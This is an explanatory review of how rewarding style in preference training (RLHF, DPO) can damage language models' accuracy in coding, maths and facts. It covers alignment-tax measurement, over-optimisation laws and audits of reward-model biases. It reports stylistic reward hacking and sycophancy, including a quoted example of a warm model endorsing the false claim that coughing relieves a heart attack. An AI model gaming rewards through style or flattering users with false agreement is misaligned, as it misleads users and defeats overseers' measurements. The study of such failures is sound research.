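# How Rewarding a Model's Style Can Damage Its Accuracy in Coding, Mathematics and Factual Tasks

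## What stylistic reward hacking is and what counts as damage

Stylistic reward hacking occurs when a language model earns higher rewards in training by changing the style of its answers, for example by making them longer, warmer or more confident, without making them more correct. Developers train these models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Those preferences depend on style as well as correctness. The more serious worry is that the same training makes the model worse at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why, partly because they measure damage differently.

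### How developers train a chat model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the answers in example conversations. SFT does not compare good answers with bad ones. The model picks up whatever the examples contain, including tone and layout.

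The next stage does compare answers. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. In many current pipelines a stronger language model does the marking, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Developers then fit a reward model to these pairs, that is, a model *r* that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* beats the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* depends only on the gap between their scores:

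$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scored answer an 88% chance of winning. Fitting adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) uses the same formula to rank models from people's votes on side-by-side answers. The formula has no term for correctness, so if annotators tend to pick the longer of two equally correct answers, a well-fitted reward model will give higher scores to longer answers.

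In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts *D*, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

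Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen reference model, typically the SFT model. The KL term measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model and follow the reward model more closely, including its errors. Developers can also omit the penalty, as Yin and colleagues did by setting β to zero in their experiments. The penalty limits only the size of the change, so a shift in tone and a shift in arithmetic are penalized equally if they move the probabilities equally far.

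Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known best solution for any reward, and turning that solution round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the next step, which is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can compute directly on preference pairs. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. If *s*(*y*) stands for the value of β log(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) on an answer *y*, the loss is

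$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Minimising this loss makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. If the preferred answers in the data are mostly longer or friendlier, the model can learn that style through DPO just as it can through a reward model. "Preference training" here refers to both methods.

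Some tasks can be rewarded without preferences. A program can compare the model's final answer with a known solution, or run its code against tests, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tone does not affect this kind of verifiable reward, but layout can, because the program must first find the answer. One of the checkers that Yin and colleagues used deducts half a point when it cannot extract a final answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) uses the term "format-based" false negative for a correct answer that receives no reward because of how it is written.

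### Style and substance

Style means the features of an answer that can change without changing its claims, such as length, formatting, tone and expressed confidence. Substance is what the answer claims or does, and people judge it by correctness, relevance and completeness. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A gives terse answers with good code and accurate facts, while model B makes more errors but writes long, attractively formatted answers. A voter choosing between them has to judge both style and substance with a single vote.

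Suppose a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. It cannot, and a model can convey this in several styles.

| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | No. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. |
| Padded | This is a common question, and the answer is quite simple. The answer is no. Coughing does not stop a heart attack. In short, if someone is having a heart attack, coughing will not stop it. |
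| Warm | What a thoughtful thing to ask, and I can see why you'd want to know! No, coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. |
| Hedged | As far as I know, no. I'm fairly sure that coughing does not stop a heart attack, though I could be mistaken. |
| Warm, with the claim altered | What a thoughtful thing to ask! Coughing can sometimes bring real relief during a heart attack. |

The plain, padded, warm and hedged answers all make the same claim. The last answer opens just like the warm one but makes a false and dangerous claim. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models for warmth, which they define as the degree to which outputs lead users to infer positive intent. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of that paper gives a real example on the same topic, in which a warm model called it "fascinating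 how it can sometimes provide relief".

The line between style and substance is not sharp. Warmth can turn into agreement with a false claim when the friendliest reply is false. Hedging can change the claim itself. "Fairly sure" keeps the claim about coughing, but "it may or may not help" would replace it with a different one. Length is also ambiguous, especially in mathematics, where the extra text may be the working that leads to the right result. Li and colleagues concede this point about their own statistical method, and give step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could increase both length and quality.

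Anyone who rewrites answers to change only their style therefore has to check that the content stayed the same. Ibrahim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o make the training answers warmer, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy, and then compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which rewrote research ideas in different styles, reports that two annotators examined 320 pairs and found that 93.1% kept the scientific substance. If about one rewrite in fifteen in a fine-tuning set had such errors, they could teach a model some falsehoods directly, and a careless reader of the results would blame the change in tone.

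The heart attack answers also show why reward hacking and damage need separate names. Suppose a reward model scores the padded answer above the plain one. A model in training can then raise its reward by padding everything it writes, while its answers stay correct. This is already stylistic reward hacking, because the reward has risen without a matching gain in substance, but accuracy has not suffered. If the reward model also scores the false answer above the plain one, training rewards the model for an error.

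### How to measure damage

The usual measure is the alignment tax, which is the score before alignment training minus the score after it, on a fixed test suite. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it with an equation of this form:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{before}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{after}}; D_{\mathrm{eval}})$$

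Φ is the score, θ stands for the model's parameters and *D*<sub>eval</sub> is the test suite. A model that falls from 80% to 76% has a tax of 4 percentage points, and one that rises to 83% has a tax of −3. The result depends on which model counts as "before". A finished chat model can score lower than the SFT model but higher than the base model, so its tax is positive when measured against the first and negative when measured against the second. The tax of preference training alone has to be measured against the model that entered that stage.

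Cross-domain damage is a narrower category, covering only losses on tasks unlike those where training rewarded the style, such as a fall in mathematics after training for friendly conversation. Kim and colleagues measure something close to this by averaging scores on several general benchmarks that do not overlap with the preference data, then subtracting the average after training from the average before. The restriction is useful because losses inside and outside the training domain call for different explanations. A model may get worse at the questions annotators judged because they rewarded wrong answers, but if it gets worse at algebra that no annotator saw, training on other tasks must have affected its algebra.

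A model's average score can also stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare models question by question and count separately the answers that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. The alignment tax on a test is the share of right answers lost minus the share gained. If a model loses ten right answers in a hundred and gains ten others, its tax is zero, but a user who needed one of the lost answers is still worse off. Harmon and colleagues also correct for guessing, because a model that guesses at random on two-option questions both before and after training will seem to have forgotten a quarter of them.

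Seven benchmarks come up repeatedly in this research.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning on school-level word problems |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics, on 500 competition problems |
| HumanEval | Programming: the model completes short functions, which must pass tests |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge and reasoning, through multiple-choice questions |
| TriviaQA | Recall of facts |
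| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge, with questions from medical exams |

Researchers can score the same benchmark in different ways. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) score TriviaQA by matching the text of the answer and turn TruthfulQA into a choice between two options. Ibrahim and colleagues put questions from both benchmarks to the model as ordinary user messages and had GPT-4o grade the replies. A friendly preamble could make a text match fail without changing GPT-4o's grade. A model choosing between two options also cannot soften a correction until it disappears, as it could in a written reply. The two groups' scores are therefore not directly comparable.

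### Four explanations of a falling score

Measuring an alignment tax does not show what caused it. Sun and colleagues attribute part of it to training updates that interfere with each other, and say that data curation, badly specified objectives, miscalibrated refusals, optimiser settings and benchmark sensitivity can also contribute. Four explanations matter most for judging whether rewarding a style did harm.

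When a model's accuracy falls, it may have lost the ability, so that no prompt will bring the fact or skill back, or it may still have the ability but behave differently. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, then partly returned, although the model never saw those facts again, so the facts must have survived the collapse. They argue that fine-tuning pushed all the old representations in a common direction, which hid the facts without erasing them, while smaller changes specific to each fact slowly did permanent harm. The same training run can therefore both hide and erase knowledge, and one accuracy figure cannot distinguish the two.

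*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model that could follow either of two policies, labelled Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on Bob's questions reduced the model's accuracy on Alice's questions to 0%, although the underlying questions were identical. The model had switched almost entirely to the Bob policy, and the paper attributes the drop to that switch rather than to lost capability.

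The usual test of whether a model still has an ability is few-shot recovery, in which the tester places a few solved examples before the question and checks whether the score comes back. The original model should get the same examples, since they may help it too. Harmon and colleagues found that this kind of prompting reduced the apparent losses of models specialised for code. Brief retraining on a handful of old examples serves the same purpose. If the score recovers in either test, the ability was still there, but a score that stays low doesn't prove the ability was lost, because the tester may have chosen poor examples.

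A score can also fall while the answers stay right, because the grader fails to extract them. Harmon and colleagues saw code-trained models put an answer inside a program, or reply with a number where the test expected an option's letter. Ordinary chat style can cause the same problem. The GSM8K grader in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) searches for several standard answer formats and, if it finds none, takes the last number in the output. If a model writes "She has 18 eggs left. You're 100% on the right track!", the grader could take 100 as the answer.

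Regrading detects correct answers that were marked wrong because of their format. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses two rounds of marking. The first counts a pure formatting error as wrong, but the second can give credit if the correct answer appears in the output. Yin and colleagues sort their base model's MATH500 errors similarly. The model solved 71.6% of the problems, reasoned wrongly on 26.6%, and reasoned correctly but misformatted the answer on the remaining 1.8%. Formatting could explain very little of that model's failure, but the same may not be true of a model just trained on chatty answers.

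The remaining possibility is that the fine-tuning data did the harm and the style did not. Training on casual conversations may weaken a model's mathematics whatever their tone, because of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test. To find out, researchers train a control model on the same data without the style, and split the total loss:

$$\underbrace{\Phi_{\mathrm{before}} - \Phi_{\mathrm{styled}}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(\Phi_{\mathrm{before}} - \Phi_{\mathrm{control}})}_{\text{due to the data}} + \underbrace{(\Phi_{\mathrm{control}} - \Phi_{\mathrm{styled}})}_{\text{due to the style}}$$

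If a model scores 80 before training, 72 after plain training and 70 after warm training, the data account for 8 of the 10 lost points and the warmth for 2. A study without the plain-trained control would attribute all 10 to warmth. The control helps identify the cause of the loss, while few-shot recovery and regrading establish what has changed in the model or its answers. Data mismatch can erase an ability, hide it or spoil the format of the answers, so a careful study would apply those two tests to the control model as well.

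The result also depends on which control the researchers pick. Shi and colleagues use a "no-tone" version, which keeps the original answers from the conversations, so it lacks both the warmth and any mistakes that rewriting introduced. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrite the answers to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This keeps a rewriting step but adds a style of its own, and terse answers might help accuracy for reasons unrelated to warmth. They acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth. The two groups drew opposite conclusions about whether warmth is to blame, and neither ran the other's control.

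## Theory: when rewarding style lowers accuracy

Over-optimisation is the best-known theory of how training on a reward goes wrong. A reward model only approximates what people prefer. Optimising against it improves a model's answers at first, but past some point the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Rewarding warmth can also lower accuracy long before that point, if the model's warm answers are wrong more often than its plain ones.

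### The over-optimisation law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where the turning point lies. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

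They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. With *a* and *b* for the two fitted coefficients (α and β in the paper), the gold score *R* starts at zero and follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

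The coefficient *a* sets the early gains and *b* sets how strongly they erode. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = *a*/2*b* for best-of-*n* and at *d* = e<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, because the KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. The coefficients differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so the same *d* doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

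Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different faults in the proxy. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would partly select for answers that the noise happened to favour. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, which concerns style, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy learns to score length highly. The optimised model then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They had seen models do this in other experiments.

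A KL penalty did not fix the problem in their tests. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and did not improve the score at a given KL, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Model size also made little difference, as language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and finds a good fit. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may not be essential. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple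 features such as length. A tight KL limit may therefore offer little protection against a style that is easy to learn.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain in gold reward is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

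where σ is the spread of gold rewards across possible answers, *K* is the KL budget, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The square root comes from a simple selection problem. The best of *n* draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean, and picking it costs a KL of about log *n*. Preference data set a second limit, because *M* comparisons carry information about at most 2*M* answers. A developer should therefore let *K* grow only about as fast as log(*pM*), since a larger budget risks over-optimisation.

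To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the peak gold score tracked √log *M* closely (*R*² = 0.992), though plain log *M* did nearly as well (0.990). Either way, more data improves the score slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log *M* by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not test human preferences or models trained by reinforcement learning.

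All of this concerns the gold score, which represents what annotators choose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what they really want. If annotators like warmth for its own sake, accuracy can fall while the gold score is still rising.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a factual question warmly or plainly, and correctly or wrongly, with the base probabilities in the table below. It is right 70% of the time. For the KL-penalised objective used in RLHF, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales so that the total is 1:

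$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward is 1 for a warm answer, correctness adds nothing to it, and β is 0.5, each warm answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

| Answer | Base model | Warmth rewarded | Warmth and correctness rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and warm | 25% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| Correct and plain | 45% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
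| Wrong and warm | 20% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Wrong and plain | 10% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| **Accuracy** | **70%** | **59.3%** | **70%** |
| **Share of warm answers** | **45%** | **85.8%** | **84.4%** |

Accuracy drops by almost 11 points because training makes the model give warm answers more often. The model has lost no knowledge, since its warm answers are still right 56% of the time and its plain answers 82% of the time. Even if every answer were warm, accuracy would be 56%, so a reward for warmth alone could not push it lower here.

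Over-optimisation does not cause this loss. The reward measures warmth perfectly, and the KL divergence is only 0.36, less than the 0.43 produced by picking the best of three samples.

Adding a small reward of 0.24 for a correct answer brings accuracy back to 70% and barely changes the share of warm answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards correspond to annotators who pick a warm answer over an equally correct plain one 73% of the time, but a correct answer over an equally warm wrong one only 56% of the time. Although these annotators would choose a warm wrong answer over a plain correct one 68% of the time, training on their preferences would still leave accuracy at 70%.

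Rewarding warmth lowers accuracy only if the base model's warm answers are wrong more often than its plain ones. If warmth and accuracy were independent, with the same 70% accuracy and 45% warmth, 31.5% of answers would be warm and right, 38.5% plain and right, 13.5% warm and wrong, and 16.5% plain and wrong. Accuracy would stay at 70% however strongly training rewarded warmth. If warm answers were right more often than plain ones, rewarding warmth would raise accuracy.

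Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. For any measurable property *g* of an answer, such as being correct, optimisation changes its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

In the example, the covariance is −0.415 and *Z* is 3.875, which gives the fall of 10.7 points. The covariance is calculated separately for each prompt. If a model is warm on hard questions and plain on easy ones, warmth and error will be linked across the whole dataset, but rewarding warmth need not lower the model's accuracy. Rewarding warmth also does little to lower accuracy on a question the model almost always gets right, because the model has few wrong answers to shift towards.

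Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Best-of-*n* selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, and its spontaneous replies might score differently.

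Strong optimisation can also lower accuracy even when correct answers score better on average, because the exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, and a few wrong answers may have very high scores.

### How training on chat can reach mathematics and code

In the worked example, the probabilities for each prompt can change independently of those for other prompts. Under this assumption, rewarding warmth in conversations would not affect the model's answer to an algebra problem outside the training prompts. A real model uses the same parameters for both, so training it to be warmer can also change its algebra answers.

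A first-order approximation shows when such a change does harm. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step of size η against it. Sun and colleagues use this approximation for safety training, and with style in place of safety it becomes

$$L_{\text{maths}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{style}}) \approx L_{\text{maths}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_{\text{maths}},\, g_{\text{style}}\rangle$$

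If the inner product of the style and mathematics gradients is negative, a step that improves style raises the mathematics loss. If it is positive, the step lowers that loss, and if it is zero, the loss does not change to first order. For example, in a model with two parameters, a style gradient of (3, 1) and a mathematics gradient of (−1, 1) have an inner product of −2, so a style step with a step size of 0.01 raises the mathematics loss by about 0.02.

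The rule holds only for small steps, and training takes thousands of them, with the gradients changing along the way. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so the actual step may point in a somewhat different direction. A higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, because a model can become less sure of a solution and still produce it. Above all, the rule gives no reason to expect the gradients for friendly chat and for mathematics to conflict, so whether they do has to be measured.

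The analysis so far also omits curvature. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety guardrails even when its gradient initially has almost no component in the directions that matter for safety. It shows that curvature in the fine-tuning loss can bend the path of training into those directions. The drift grows with the square of training time, and the damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, so early in training the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of time. Training for twice as long would then do about 16 times the damage.

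The proof assumes that the original model is already optimal on the skill in question. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so the first-order rule would predict no harm. The optimality assumption is hard to accept for mathematics, where most models can still improve. Their gradients are not zero, so chat training could raise or lower their mathematics loss.

### Other proposed mechanisms

Style might also take up space that content needs. If a developer caps the length of answers, or the reward penalises long ones, a friendly opening leaves less room for the working. This is a hypothesis, and it applies only when space is short.

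Models may also learn warmth and agreement together, because in the human text they are trained on, people who are being kind often avoid contradicting someone. Annotators could reinforce the link. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour an answer because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake, and conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

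If warmth and agreement are linked in this way, training examples that combine warmth with disagreement should weaken the link. Cheung and Yang (2026) took a similar approach in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They rewrote training conversations so that the user was sceptical and blunt, and the assistant was warm and calming without giving in. The resulting models stayed warm and generally complied with fewer harmful requests than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites. Measurements of the models' internal activations suggested that warmth and compliance had become less closely linked. However, the main tests covered safety, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell modestly in all four models.

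Finally, distribution shift from narrow training data can cause a model to forget skills, whatever the style. This explanation is compatible with gradient conflict and curvature, which describe how a model's mathematical ability drifts while it trains only on conversation.

The mechanisms predict losses in different places.

| Mechanism | Where losses should appear | What should prevent or reverse them |
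|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Late in training, after answer quality has peaked | Earlier stopping or a better reward model |
| Style and error occur together | On prompts where the model's warm answers are less accurate than its plain ones | A reward for correctness |
| Gradient conflict | On any task whose gradient opposes the style gradient, even one unrelated to conversation | Removing the conflicting part of each update |
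| Competition for length | On long, multi-step problems with a length limit | A higher limit |
| Warmth learned together with agreement | Where the user states a false belief, and much less in bare arithmetic | Training examples that are warm and disagree |
| Narrow training data | In a control model trained on the same conversations in a plain style as well | Mixing mathematics and code into the training data |

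Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same training run. A model might score a few points lower in mathematics because its training data was narrow, and also become more likely to accept a user's false claims because of its warmth. Averaging the results of both kinds of test would hide the difference between these two effects.

### When the loss is avoidable

The small correctness reward in the worked example is a case of a general result. Shapira and colleagues show how to stop optimisation from making a model more sycophantic while changing the optimised policy as little as possible. They subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Their formula gives a penalty of 0.24 when applied to wrong answers in the worked example. The proof relies on a reliable detector of the unwanted behaviour and a policy that can reach the exact optimum. In mathematics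 a program can often serve as the detector, but in open conversation the detector will make mistakes, and training against it may teach the model to exploit them.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric account that does include shared representations. It treats alignment as a shift in the model's internal activations, with a maximum size *B* set by the KL penalty. Safety and a capability such as mathematics each correspond to a direction, with an angle α between them. The largest safety gain Δ<sub>S</sub> for a given change Δ<sub>C</sub> in the capability is

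$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

If the capability does not change, the gain is *B* sin α. At an angle of 60°, training could therefore obtain 87% of the maximum gain without changing the model's mathematical ability. The derivation does not depend on the goal being safety, so it could also apply to warmth.

For a single capability, the tax rate that Young derives from this picture equals cos²α. This rate measures how closely two goals are linked, but not whether the link helps or hurts, because squaring the cosine gives the same result at 0° and 180°. At 0°, the equation reduces to Δ<sub>S</sub> = Δ<sub>C</sub>, so safety and the capability rise together, although Young describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. Directly opposed goals have an angle of 180°.

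Young also divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that does not. The first part arises because a model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so even unrelated features overlap slightly. If their directions are random, 100 unrelated capabilities in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations would add about 100/4,096, or 2.4%, to the rate. The second part comes from links in the structure of the data, which remain at any model size. If human text links warmth to agreement, a larger model trained on similar text would still link them. These conclusions assume that the model encodes each goal as a straight direction, that the shift is small, and that average behaviour is what matters.

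*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the weight changes produced by useful and harmful fine-tuning and finds that they overlap strongly, with no distinct set of directions for safety. This casts doubt on methods that try to separate goals in the weights, though it does not refute Young, whose theory concerns activations. However, Niu et al. (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that one such method, a form of projection, preserves a model's core abilities while still allowing progress on safety. Projection helps only if enough of the desired update remains after the conflicting part is removed.

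*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the broadest guarantee. It replaces the single reward with a list of requirements, such as "warm enough in chat" and "accurate enough in algebra", each with its own data, loss and pass mark. Once a model passes a requirement, doing better on it brings no further benefit, so extra warmth cannot make up for bad algebra. Each round of training produces a model from a weighted mix of the requirements, then gives more weight to those the model failed. The final system picks one of these models at random for each use, and the paper proves that on average this system meets every requirement.

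The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. It assumes that a single model exists that passes every requirement by a margin, and that the training procedure comes close to the best possible model for any weighting. Anyone who believes that warmth and accuracy are fundamentally incompatible will reject the first assumption, and the theorem does not prove them wrong. The theorem is also far from a practical recipe. With three requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, and 95% confidence, about 14,000 rounds are enough according to the theorem, and each round requires training a separate model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the listed requirements extends to others, so a developer who lists algebra and code but omits medicine gets no guarantee about medical answers.

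## Audits of reward models: which styles are rewarded

Researchers can test which styles a reward model favours without training a chat model on it. In these audits, they have found strong preferences for formatting, mixed results for length and warmth, and a fairly consistent penalty for expressing doubt.

### Two ways to audit a reward model

The simpler design scores many answers and checks whether the scores rise with a feature such as length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, did this with 4,000 answers from an SFT model. Their reward model, trained on Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" comparisons, gave clearly higher scores to longer answers. Preference data can also be checked for a link with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the longer answer was preferred in 58%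 of its test pairs from the Anthropic data.

Such correlations are hard to interpret because a longer answer may also be more complete. They also depend on how long the compared answers are. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length among short answers and levelled off among long ones.

The other design uses counterfactual pairs, meaning two answers to the same prompt that differ, ideally, only in the feature under test. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For a pair with the feature (*y*<sup>+</sup>) and without it (*y*<sup>−</sup>), they calculate

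$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reward model scores *y*<sup>+</sup> higher and *h<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if most of three human annotators prefer it. Skew alone can hide disagreement. If a reward model and the annotators each favour flattery in half the pairs, they could still disagree on every pair.

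The two designs can give opposite results for the same model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length across a broad benchmark, and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) found 0.34 on its own preference pairs. Yet when Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to mathematics questions, this model gave the padded versions lower scores. This may be partly because some prompts attract both longer answers and higher scores. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between length and reward was only 0.10 across the five models. The comparison within a prompt is the relevant one for training, because the covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues applies to each prompt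 separately.

### Length and formatting

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features with 100 pairs each, on four reward models trained on the same public dataset. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the annotators preferred it in 33.7%. For unnecessary jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models scored the version with list formatting higher in 89.5% of pairs, but the annotators preferred it about as often, so strongly rewarding a style is not always a mistake.

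Each human percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, because Bharadwaj and colleagues had only about 90 pairs per feature after removing ties and split votes. The agreement rate they report for length implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one pair in six. Some of the measured miscalibration, which averaged 39.4% over the five features, must come from this noise. The rewrites also changed content as well as style. In the published example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol.

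Newer reward models can be biased against longer answers. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on GSM8K questions, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171. They then repeated the test with the correct answer padded to about 477 words. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often, sometimes preferring the shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected the bias.

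Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conducted the most detailed audit of formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each of six patterns, they collected 200 answers containing the pattern, removed it, and asked GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would prefer the version with the pattern about 50% of the time.

| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | Median of six open models | Range of the six |
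|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 90% | 96% | 38–99% |
| Lists | 76% | 76% | 50–94% |
| Links | 87% | 63% | 27–85% |
| Exclamation marks | 81% | 51% | 29–78% |
| Emojis | 87% | 42% | 15–97% |
| Affirmative tone | 89% | 39% | 21–85% |

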